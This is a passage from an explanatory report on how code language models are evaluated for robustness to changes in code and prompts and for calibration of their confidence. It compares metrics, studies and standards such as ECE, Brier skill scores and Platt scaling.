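Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, explain why a score alone may not justify using a model. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised trial, records when doctors overrule it and watches for changes in calibration. The other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first can defend its decision to use the model. Srivastava and Sah want each organisation to state in advance how much confidence a decision requires,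 but they don't prescribe a level.

A fixed public test also loses value as developers train for it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that it may come to measure familiarity with the test instead of the original property. Hidden questions reduce this problem but make a test's faults harder for outsiders to find. The faults in τ-bench affected the many people who used it. Researchers found them by reading its tasks and the agents' records, which outsiders can't do with a secret test. A hidden test would therefore need independent auditors who can see the questions.

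Full disclosure doesn't guarantee comparable results. The two laboratories described earlier tested "robustness" in different ways, so even if both published every detail, a buyer still couldn't compare their results.

Official guidance now takes a middle position. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for comment in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft on behalf of nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to always score answers the same way, but to let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find the best a model can do. For code models, that could mean running every model's code against the same tests while giving each model a prompt that suits it.

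This settles much of the argument about procedure, but it doesn't settle which tasks belong in the test. Researchers could check for convergent validity by running several well-documented robustness tests on the same code models. If the tests ranked the models in a similar order, one shared test could replace the others. If the rankings differed, a standard based on a single test would adopt one meaning of "robustness" and leave out others that buyers may care about more.

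## Robustness: which changes a model should withstand

A robust model performs just as well when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter, but people disagree about which changes those are. ISO 24029, an international standard quoted in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026), defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", which no evaluator can test.

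A standard for robustness has to list the changes that a model should withstand, because some changes should affect its output. If a developer asks for a function that sorts a list in "ascending order" and then changes that phrase to "from smallest to largest", the new code has to do the same job as the old, but if she changes it to "descending order", a good model has to write different code. A model that returned the same program for every request would be useless, even though no change of wording would affect it.

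### One function altered in four ways

Suppose the developer asks for "the numbers that appear in both lists, without repeats and in ascending order", and a model writes a correct function:

```python
def common(a, b):
    result = []
    for x in sorted(set(a)):
        if x in b:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

Evaluators can paraphrase the request, for example as "the distinct numbers that two lists share, from smallest to largest", and run the same tests on the code the model writes. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) automated ten kinds of rewording, including typos, random capitals, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into German and back.

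The other changes are to the code itself, so they test a model that has to read, finish or repair a program. Evaluators can rename the function and its variables:

```python
def f(v1, v2):
    v3 = []
    for v4 in sorted(set(v1)):
        if v4 in v2:
            v3.append(v4)
    return v3
```

They can restructure the program, here with a roundabout condition and two lines that never do anything:

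```python
def common(a, b):
    result = []
    for x in sorted(set(a)):
        if not (x not in b):
            result.append(x)
        if False:
            result.clear()
    return result
```

Or they can add a misleading comment, which Python ignores:

```python
def common(a, b):
    # Keep the numbers in a that are missing from b
    result = []
    for x in sorted(set(a)):
        if x in b:
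            result.append(x)
    return result
```

In a common test called output prediction, evaluators show a model the code and an input and ask what the code returns. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], every version returns [2, 3], but a model that relied on the comment would answer [5, 8].

Two tests with the same name can change code in different ways. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) renames variables with placeholders, which removes any help the original names gave. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) uses common names drawn at random from 50 large Python projects, so a list of numbers might get the name of something unrelated.

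The effect also depends on the original code. Lam and colleagues renamed variables in two sets of programs and tested 17 models on each. In one set, the functions already had the meaningless name "f", and accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The other set contained people's solutions to programming puzzles, with descriptive function names, and accuracy fell by 8.2 points.

### Does the meaning really stay the same?

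Evaluators can check altered code by running it. Lam and colleagues ran every altered program on the input in the question and confirmed that it still worked. This check is enough for output prediction, because the model only has to answer for that input. It doesn't show that two programs agree on all inputs, and as Paul and colleagues point out, no general method can decide that for every pair of programs.

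More testing gives stronger evidence that two programs behave the same. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) studied the automatic translation of C programs into Rust. They ran each translation and its original on generated inputs until the results differed or time ran out. They call a run without differences a strong indication of equivalence, but not proof.

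Evaluators can't check whether a paraphrased prompt keeps its meaning by running it, so they have to ask people. Wang and colleagues showed 150 pairs of original and altered prompts to five annotators who knew Python. In 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five said that the meaning was exactly the same. In the other 10%, the rewording may be partly responsible for a wrong answer. The annotators also rated the altered prompts as less natural, at 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 for the originals.

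Automatic rewording can change a request's meaning or make it incomprehensible. Paul and colleagues replace words with others that occur in similar contexts, but such words don't always have similar meanings. For example, the second-closest word to "write" was "read". One of their reworded requests asks for a program "to replace a specified protagonist while another character". They keep such requests on purpose, since people also choose words badly. But a human programmer couldn't tell what that request means either, so evaluators learn little about a model when it fails on it.

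Although misleading comments leave a program's behaviour unchanged, they also carry information about what the programmer intended. A model predicting what the code returns should ignore a false comment, but a model repairing the code should take it into account, because the conflict between code and comment may be the only sign of a fault. Misleading comments therefore belong among the changes a model should withstand when predicting output, but not when repairing code.

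Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments, to test whether misleading comments lowered their accuracy only because they had not been given this instruction. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer immediately, misleading comments cut its accuracy from 67.8% to 39.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. When it could reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction brought it back to 82.1%. So a misunderstanding about the role of comments explains some of the decline, but not most of it when the model answers immediately.

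### From pass rates to a robustness score

The models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2022 are long obsolete, but researchers still use the metrics from that study. For each task and each kind of change, they usually create five variants and then calculate three figures.

- The worst-case pass rate, W, is the share of tasks that the model solves under every variant.
- The relative drop is (P − W) / P, where P is the pass rate on the original prompts.
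- The rate of change in either direction is (L + G) / N. L is the number of tasks that the model solved originally but failed under at least one variant, G is the number that it failed originally but solved under at least one variant, and N is the number of tasks.

The last metric counts an improvement as instability, which Wang and colleagues admit is arguable. Their reasoning makes sense for a developer whose request fails, because she cannot know that a slightly different wording would have worked. One of the largest models in their study, CodeGen-16B-mono, solved 50 of HumanEval's 164 tasks in the original wording but only 21 under every rewording, a relative drop of 58%. Results changed in one direction or the other for the equivalent of 58 tasks, or 35% of the total, and roughly half of those changes were improvements.

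Other researchers use the simpler ratio that Rabanser and colleagues apply to agents, which divides the average pass rate under changed conditions by the original pass rate. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) subtract this ratio from 1 in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* and call the result "RD", for relative degradation. Wang and colleagues also use "RD", for robust drop, but theirs is the worst-case figure, so the two RDs measure different quantities.

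The choice of formula can determine which model ranks higher. The table shows two invented models attempting 100 tasks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the original wording | 60 | 80 |
| Solved on average under the five paraphrases | 57 | 72 |
| Solved under all five paraphrases | 42 | 60 |
| Ratio of average to original (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
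| Relative worst-case drop (lower is better) | 30% | 25% |

Model A scores better on the ratio and model B on the worst-case drop. This can happen if A has 18 fragile tasks but fails each under only one paraphrase, and also solves a few tasks that it had originally failed, so its average hardly falls. B has 20 fragile tasks and fails each under two paraphrases, which lowers its average more. If evaluators counted lost tasks instead of using a share, A would score better on that measure too, with 18 lost tasks to B's 20.

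B is still the better choice for a developer who wants correct code, because it solves more tasks in the original wording, on average and in the worst case. Relative scores can make a weak model look better than it is, as with Claude 3 Haiku's robustness score. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues changed only the function names in HumanEval in 2022, CodeGen-6B-mono solved 14.6% of the tasks under every change and InCoder-6B solved 9.8%. But CodeGen had started from a higher pass rate, and its relative drop was 44%, compared with 36% for InCoder.

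Worst-case figures also depend on the number of variants, because each additional variant is another chance to fail. Randomness in a model's output can also look like sensitivity to wording. The erratic model described earlier, which solves any task about four times in five, would have a relative drop of 59% even if all five "variants" were exact copies of the original request. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by always taking the model's most likely next token. Evaluators who test a model at its normal settings should also repeat the original request five times and subtract the resulting drop from the one measured with the variants.

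### How much recent models lose

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broader evaluation of code models, reused the changes from Lam and colleagues to test 16 models on output prediction. Seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and nine answered directly. The table gives the average decline as a share of each model's original accuracy.

| Change to the program | 7 reasoning models | 9 models answering directly | All 16 |
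|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, rewritten conditions and useless code together | 2.6% | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| Misleading comments | 7.4% | 22.7% | 16.0% |
| Misleading messages that the program prints | 3.5% | 26.6% | 16.5% |
| Plausible but false hints about the result | 4.9% | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| Average | 4.6% | 21.5% | 14.1% |

These are relative declines, not percentage points. GPT-4o started at 73.1% and lost 20.7% of that, which left it at about 58%. The paper's text gives the decline for misleading comments as 20.0%, but its results for individual models average 16.0%.

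Gao and colleagues conclude that current models have severe robustness problems, but that strong reasoning models keep their average decline within 3%. Three of the seven reasoning models did so: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Another, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost 12.3% on average and 27.6% when the comments were misleading. The overall average decline of 14.1% depends heavily on the mix of models, and would be much lower with more reasoning models. It also depends on how the four kinds of change are weighted. Gao and colleagues count them equally, but if the structural changes had half of the weight, as they do in Lam and colleagues' study, the average decline for the same 16 models would be about 12.4%.

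A robustness test that measures only accuracy can also miss changes that make a model more expensive for users who pay by the token. Lam and colleagues found that false hints lowered the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, by only about 1 percentage point on the puzzle solutions, but more than doubled the average length of its reasoning. On four of the 479 questions, it produced over 32,000 tokens. In one of these cases, it worked out the right answer early on, doubted it because of the hint, and then repeated "Hmm" thousands of times.

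### Newer tests of execution, reasoning and wording

By 2026, the best models answered nearly all the original output-prediction questions correctly, so any fragility would be visible only on altered versions. Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Pro and smaller open models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Nemotron families.

| Accuracy | Original programs | Restructured programs | Renamed variables |
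|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on the original programs but about 20 points apart on the altered ones. Each model ran at its default settings, so GPT-5.2 might do better if it spent longer on each question.

Spiess and colleagues also kept 684 programs unchanged and gave each one ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 gave the right output for 79.6% of the new inputs, but was right on every input for only 56.1% of the programs. Gemini 3 Pro was right on every input for 97.2% of the programs. A new input usually changes the correct answer, so this test measures whether a model understands the program well enough to apply it to other cases, rather than whether it ignores irrelevant changes. A developer may care more about that understanding. A standard could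 reasonably include such a test but should report it separately.

The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt to tell GPT-5.2 to keep track of data types and possible errors. The model then scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. Measured by the ratio of new to original accuracy, it had become almost perfectly robust, but it was less accurate on both sets of inputs than before. One possible explanation is that the model had seen the well-known original questions during training and recognised them only in their usual form.

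These results concern reading code. Liu, Song and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning protects a model against seven kinds of misspelling and rewording when it writes code. The reasoning helped in some conditions and hurt in others, whereas Lam and colleagues had found that it usually helps with output prediction. In one case, irregular capital letters in a request led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to plan a different algorithm. This isn't necessarily a fault, since two different programs can both be correct. A robustness test should therefore check whether the code still works rather than whether it looks the same.

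The evidence from this comparison is limited. It relies mainly on two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, because the researchers dropped CodeLlama after reasoning made it less accurate even on unchanged requests. They included GPT-OSS-20B for reference, but it always reasons, so they couldn't test it without reasoning. When DeepSeek-Coder answered directly at the lower temperature setting, it solved only about 22 of the 298 original tasks (7.4%) in one benchmark, so a single task changes its relative degradation by more than 4 percentage points. The researchers also warned the models in the prompts that altered requests might contain noise, which an ordinary user wouldn't do.

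Paul and colleagues look for the smallest change to a request that breaks a model's code. For each of 900 Java tasks, they generate paraphrases, sort them by their distance from the original request, and test them in that order until the model writes a program that behaves differently. On average, replacing two or three words was enough. This measure is easy to interpret and takes little computation, since it needs fewer than 17 queries to the model per task. Smaller changes were enough to break the code for complex tasks than for simple ones.

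But the models were Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon, all several generations old, and some of the paraphrases were nonsense. The results also depend on how evaluators measure the distance between two sentences. One measure showed Gemini Pro to be significantly more robust than each of the other three models, while two others couldn't distinguish any of the four. The method also compares each program with the one the model wrote for the original request, so a model that makes the same mistake every time appears robust.

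Sensitivity to changes matters less when a system checks its output. In the C-to-Rust translation system that Weiss and colleagues studied, a compiler and the comparison tests reject faulty Rust code and send the errors back to the model. With this feedback, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 differed much less in both success rate and robustness. Varying the C code sometimes improved the results, because each variant gave the model another chance to find a translation that passed. A company with strong automatic checks may therefore not need to pay extra for a robust model, which a score for the model alone would not show.

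### What would make scores comparable

The disagreement over formulas is the easiest to settle. If laboratories published the result of every attempt at every task, in its original form and in each variant, anyone could calculate the ratio, the worst-case drop and the changes in either direction. A standard could also require laboratories to report the original pass rate beside any relative score, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend for reliability.

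Laboratories would also have to use the same task (writing, completing, repairing or predicting the output of code), original programs, number of variants and repeated runs, and prompt, including any warning about noise. They would need a shared rule for rejecting variants that change the meaning. For code, they could check that the variant and the original produce the same outputs on many inputs, and for paraphrases, they could require several human readers to agree that the meaning is unchanged.

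Agreeing on the changes themselves is harder, because the ranking of models depends on the change. Lam and colleagues found that misleading comments reduced accuracy on output prediction by 8.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. False hints reversed the order, reducing Claude's accuracy by 25.3% and Gemini's by 12.5%. Both changes add false statements to a program without affecting what it does, yet a buyer would choose a different model depending on which change the standard included.

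A workable standard could begin with changes that almost everybody agrees should not matter, such as renamed variables, different spacing and careful paraphrases, and report a score for each. It could treat misleading comments separately, as conflicting information, and state the correct response for each task. Whether the test should include typos, random capitals or deliberately tangled code depends on what users are likely to give the model, which a laboratory can't learn by testing the model.

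## Calibration: whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Even a robust code model gets some functions wrong, and a developer wants to know how likely a given function is to be faulty. For the one-off script described earlier, skipping the review is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is below 17%. If the model were calibrated, a confidence of 0.9 would mean a 10% chance of a fault, which would justify skipping the review. It would not justify skipping it if half of the functions the model rates at 0.9 were faulty.

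### How to score calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if, among all the outputs to which it gives confidence p, a share p are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of outputs, so whether a single function is correct can't confirm or refute a confidence of 0.9. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, for example if it solves one task in ten and always gives a confidence of 0.1.

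Few outputs have exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort them into bins, usually ten of equal width, and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|.

Here nᵢ is the number of outputs in bin i, N is the total, and the other two terms are the share of correct outputs and the average confidence in that bin. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of

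(p − y)²

over all outputs, where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

A Brier score is hard to interpret alone, so evaluators compare it with the score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate r, the overall share of correct outputs, and gives it as the confidence every time. That forecaster's Brier score is r(1 − r), and the skill score is

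1 − Brier / (r(1 − r)).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, the base-rate forecaster has 0, and anything worse is negative.

Suppose two models each write 100 snippets of code, and 72 of each model's snippets are correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.72 on all 100 | 0.9 on 70 snippets, 0.3 on 30 |
| Correct | 72 of 100 | 66 of the 70, 6 of the 30 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 |
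| Brier score | 0.2016 | 0.09 |
| Skill score | 0 | about 0.55 |

Model B is slightly underconfident in its first group (94.3% correct at a confidence of 90%) and overconfident in its second (20% correct at a confidence of 30%). Weighted by group size, each gap adds 0.03 to its ECE. Model A has a perfect ECE, but a developer can't use its confidence to decide which snippets to check. Model B's confidence is useful for this despite its worse ECE, because it separates a group of snippets that is nearly always right from one that is usually wrong.

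The Brier score reflects this difference. It equals r(1 − r), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating good outputs from bad ones. For model B, that is 0.2016 + 0.0043 − 0.1159 = 0.09. The first term depends only on accuracy, which is the problem Ren and colleagues raised. The skill score removes part of this effect. If one model is 50% accurate, another is 80% accurate, and each always states its own accuracy as its confidence, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.16, but both have a skill score of 0. Accuracy can still affect the skill score, though. If both models always claimed 100% confidence, their skill scores would be −1 and −0.25.

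ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Model B's average confidence over all 100 snippets is exactly 0.72, so an evaluator who used a single bin would report an ECE of 0 for Model B too.

### Where a confidence for code comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. Evaluators can combine these into one confidence score for the whole output by averaging them, or by multiplying them to get the probability of the entire sequence. Alternatively, they can show the model its finished code and prompt it for a confidence number, such as "85%", or ask whether the code is correct and use the probability the model assigns to the answer "true".

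The average and the product of token probabilities can differ greatly for the same code. If a line has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the average is 0.95 but the product is only 0.36. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.10, the average is still about 0.95, but the product falls to 0.08. The low-probability token might be a comparison operator that makes the line wrong, or a variable name for which several choices would have worked. Token probabilities can't distinguish these cases because they measure how predictable the text is, not whether the program works correctly.

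*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) compared these sources using GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all long superseded. The three tasks were to write short functions for 164 HumanEval exercises and 880 similar ones, complete a missing line in 1,988 functions from real Python projects, and repair single-line faults from two collections of 120 and 3,000 examples. For the two measures based on token probabilities, ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. When GPT-3.5's average token probability for a completed line was above 90%, only 52% of the lines passed their tests.

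The table gives GPT-3.5's results, with ECE first and skill second. The researchers also included a baseline that ignores the model's probabilities and gives higher confidence to longer code.

| Source of confidence | Completing a line | Writing a function (HumanEval) | Repairing a fault (120 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46, −0.87 | 0.23, −0.18 | 0.73, −3.39 |
| Whole-sequence probability | 0.15, −0.03 | 0.63, −1.70 | 0.28, −0.63 |
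| Stated number | 0.42, −0.92 | 0.22, −0.24 | 0.60, −2.72 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.16, −0.13 | 0.37, −0.47 | 0.04, +0.05 |
| Length of the code | 0.46, −0.99 | 0.15, −0.03 | 0.60, −2.43 |

No confidence source is best in every case. Whole-sequence probability does comparatively well on single lines but badly on functions, probably because multiplying many probabilities gives a tiny number even for good code. On HumanEval, code length had a lower ECE than any of the four real sources. Only one entry has positive skill, and it comes from 120 examples. Spiess and colleagues examined that case more closely and did not find good calibration there either. For comparison, they cite the German weather service, which treats a skill of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

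### Rescaling, and how it can mislead

If a model is consistently overconfident, evaluators can correct its numbers afterwards. Platt scaling, the usual method, takes a set of outputs already marked correct or wrong and fits the curve

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(ws + b)),

where s is the original confidence or its logarithm, and w and b are the two numbers to fit. With w = 6 and b = −5, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.67, 0.8 becomes 0.45 and 0.5 becomes 0.12.

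Across all the models, tasks and sources that Spiess and colleagues tested, Platt scaling cut the mean ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of this improvement does not make the confidence more informative. If the original confidence has no relation to correctness, the best fit sets w close to 0, and every output gets the same new confidence, the base rate. The model is then like model A in the example above, with an ECE near zero and no skill. The researchers call this "bucket collapse". It happened to GPT-3.5's stated confidence on line completion, where rescaling raised the skill from −0.92 to exactly 0, so the confidence was no longer misleading but still uninformative.

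Some confidence sources were informative once rescaled. On HumanEval, rescaling raised the skill score of GPT-3.5's whole-sequence probability from −1.70 to 0.15. On the repair tasks, no source scored above 0.05 even after rescaling.

Platt scaling with a positive w never changes the order of the outputs, so it can't help a developer decide which of two functions to check first. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports the same problem in seven models that classify code as faulty or vulnerable. For one of its measures, rescaling with a more flexible curve reduced ECE from 0.72 to 0.001, yet the measure remained worse than others for deciding which predictions to accept. Because ECE is an average over bins, it can also be low when one bin has a large gap. For another measure, each of three rescaling methods raised the largest gap in any single bin from 48.5 to at least 83.3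 percentage points.

Rescaling also needs marked examples from the right kind of task. In the 2024 study, rescaling sometimes needed more than 64 of them to give positive skill, and results kept improving into the hundreds. A curve fitted on one set of function-writing exercises worked on the other, where GPT-3.5's skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when a curve fitted on line completion was applied to writing functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. GPT-3.5 completed about a third of the lines correctly but solved 65% to 72% of the function exercises, and functions are longer, so the same whole-sequence probability corresponds to a different chance of being correct. A company that buys a "calibrated" model and uses it for a different kind of task could get confidence scores that predict correctness far worse than the base rate does.

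Spiess and colleagues also got an encouraging result for line completion by giving GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, each marked right or wrong, before asking whether the new one was correct. Random examples made calibration worse, but examples similar to the new code produced a skill of 0.08, or 0.15 after rescaling. This again requires a store of marked results from the same kind of work.

### What counts as correct

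Calibration compares confidence with correctness, so the result depends on how "correct" is defined. When GPT-3.5 completed lines of code, 33% of its completions passed the project's tests, but only 24% matched the original line exactly. About half of the passing completions differed from the original. Some completions matched the original but failed, because some tests gave different results depending on network conditions or the order in which they ran. A model that assigned 0.33 confidence to every completion would be perfectly calibrated when judged by the tests but overconfident by 9 percentage points when judged by exact match. Spiess and colleagues found that unscaled confidence on line completion was well calibrated only for exact match. That measure is the closest to what token probabilities predict, but the least relevant to a developer who just wants working code.

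How well calibrated a model appears depends on how its answers are marked. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, asked 14 openly available models to fix security weaknesses in 1,041 pieces of JavaScript and TypeScript code, and marked the answers in three ways. For Llama-3.1-70B, 9.7% of the fixes matched the human fix exactly, 31.2% brought the code closer to it, and 72.9% removed the warning from an automatic code checker without causing new ones. If the model reported 73% confidence in every fix, it would be almost perfectly calibrated by the third standard and overconfident by 63 percentage points by the first.

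None of the three is obviously right. Exact match rejects good alternatives, "closer" accepts fixes that still don't work, and the checker detects only the problems it has rules for. Faulty tests distort calibration too, as the errors in τ-bench's answer keys showed.

### Confidence in a line or an edit

When a model revises existing code, it copies most of its output from the original. The copied tokens have probabilities near 1, so an average over all tokens obscures the few that matter. Lin and colleagues therefore tried using the lowest token probability in the whole revision as the measure of confidence.

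This worked better for repairing ordinary bugs. After Platt scaling, average token probability fell into a single bin for five of the 14 models and never filled more than three of the ten bins. The lowest token probability filled five to nine bins, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.07 when only an exact match counted as correct. A developer could therefore use it to tell a revision with a 20% chance of being right from one with a 70% chance, which isn't possible when all the scores fall into one bin.

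The fitted curve worked less well when models revised code in response to a reviewer's comment, where ECE stayed between 0.06 and 0.21. The researchers suggest that such comments allow many valid edits, so a low probability may only mean that the model had several good options. They also fitted the curve on older code reviews from a different source, which could have caused some of the error. Grouping examples by similar code and fitting a separate curve to each group reduced ECE for 11 of the 14 models and increased it for one. But these figures come from the best of several settings for each model, so gains may be smaller in ordinary use.

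A single confidence score for a long function doesn't show the developer which lines are doubtful. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to estimate the chance that each line is correct. They had GPT-4o and a small Qwen model write solutions to 1,775 problems. When a solution failed its tests, they gave stronger models the test results and any available reference solution, and asked for the smallest change that would make it pass. They counted the unchanged lines as correct.

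For GPT-4o's code, the lowest token probability in each line had a skill of −0.34. Rescaling raised the skill to 0.03 and gave an ECE of 0.01, another near-collapse. A probe did much better, with a skill of 0.17 before rescaling and 0.19 after. The probe is a small classifier, trained here on the internal activations of a model with only 0.5 billion parameters as that model reads the code. A small model can therefore be useful for assessing code from a far larger one.

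These figures come from training and testing on the same mixture of four problem sets. When the researchers trained the probe on three sets and tested it on the most realistic one, drawn from popular GitHub projects, its skill on GPT-4o's lines was 0.06, or 0.08 after rescaling. On HumanEval, its skill was −0.47 before rescaling and zero after.

Part of the drop may be due to the mixture of problems. GPT-4o solved 85% of the HumanEval problems but 24% of those from GitHub. A test might combine equal numbers of problems from two sets, with success rates of 85% and 25%. A forecaster who can tell only which set a problem comes from, and predicts that set's average success rate, would have a skill of about 0.36 on the combined test and zero on each set. A probe could gain skill in the same way without learning to find faults.

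### Confidence that code is secure

Security is a harder case for the developer, because insecure code often works normally until someone attacks it. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 answers to 100 Python tasks chosen for their security risks. They ran functional tests and simulated attacks on each answer, and asked the models how confident they were that the code was secure.

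| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure answers | 12–15% | 16–17% | 5–7% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Insecure despite a confidence of at least 0.8, as a share of all answers | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| ECE counting only code that works | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Treating the third row as the failure rate of confident answers, as the paper does at one point, understates the danger. Only about 14% of GPT-4o mini's answers were secure. Even if all of those secure answers had high confidence, at least 70% of its high-confidence answers would have been insecure.

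For the last row, the researchers asked the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but counted any code that failed those tests as insecure. A model could therefore be right that its code would be secure if it worked, and still appear overconfident. Removing the broken code cut ECE by 31% to 39%, so this mismatch probably explains a good part of the error, but not most of it. The mismatch also complicates the paper's finding that models judge security better than they judge whether code works.

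One confidence measure in the study had an expected calibration error (ECE) of almost zero. For each task, it used the share of 20 answers that passed the security tests as the confidence for each answer. This measure can't be badly calibrated because it is calculated from the results it is meant to predict, and a developer who had those results wouldn't need it.

Calibration was worse again on 125 tasks that required a security fix in a real project, where ECE rose to between 0.70 and 0.73. Depending on the model, between 45% and 82% of the increase came from fixes that stopped the project from compiling, which automatically counted as insecure. But the models had been confident in those fixes too, so a developer who relied on that confidence would have been wrong.

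### Frontier models and agents

The models in most of these studies are well behind today's best. Newer models tend to be better calibrated, but not reliably, and much of the recent evidence is about question answering or reasoning, not code.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, against 0.48 for the others. The higher figure is encouraging, but a model that was always 20 points too confident could still have a perfect correlation. The paper also reports that 91.4% of the confidence figures from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which suggests that stated confidence partly reflects habits of language.

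On tasks that involve filling gaps in proofs, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.12 to 0.13, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model there but had an ECE of 0.27, so accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. Recent models can also be poorly calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Some of that gap will reflect accuracy, but a model that gave 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated.

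The gap between confidence and accuracy is much larger for coding agents. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes across several files of a real project. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

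| | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, the standard reviewer gave an 85% chance of being correct to a one-line fix that looked sensible but failed. The bug-hunting reviewer gave the same fix 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

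For GPT, however, the new instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad changes. Platt scaling of the original estimates gave an ECE of 0.01 without any extra review. But those estimates had ranked a successful change above a failed one only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and rescaling can't improve the ranking.

ECE can improve without a model getting better at telling which tasks will succeed. When Claude estimated its chance of success during a task, its average confidence was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Its ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.19 and then rose slightly to 0.21. Confidence fell by similar amounts whether the task was going to succeed or fail. ECE improved mainly because average confidence moved closer to the true success rate of 27%.

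### What a standard would have to fix

A standard would have to specify the tasks, what counts as correct, the source of the confidence and the exact wording of any question to the model. It would also have to specify whether the number applies to a line, a function or a finished change to a project.

Vendors will want to rescale confidence scores before evaluation, and they have a reasonable case, since users only see the final number. But an evaluator who allows this should fit the rescaling curve on one set of tasks and score the result on others that resemble the intended use. The report should then give ECE, the skill score and the base rate for each kind of task. A collapsed score would show up as a low ECE with a skill score of zero. As with robustness, publishing every result would let readers try other formulas.

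Chance alone produces some calibration error, and it produces more when there are fewer outputs. If a perfectly calibrated model's outputs are spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE will average about 0.10 with 100 outputs and still about 0.03 with 1,000.

Researchers don't agree on a threshold either. Siddiq and colleagues describe an ECE of 0.01 or less as typical of a well-calibrated model, while *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* says most calibration researchers would find 0.12 to 0.13 respectable. On a test with 100 outputs spread over ten bins, Model A would pass both thresholds, but a perfectly calibrated model would usually fail the first and could easily fail the second.

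## Uncertainty: whether a model can signal which answers to check

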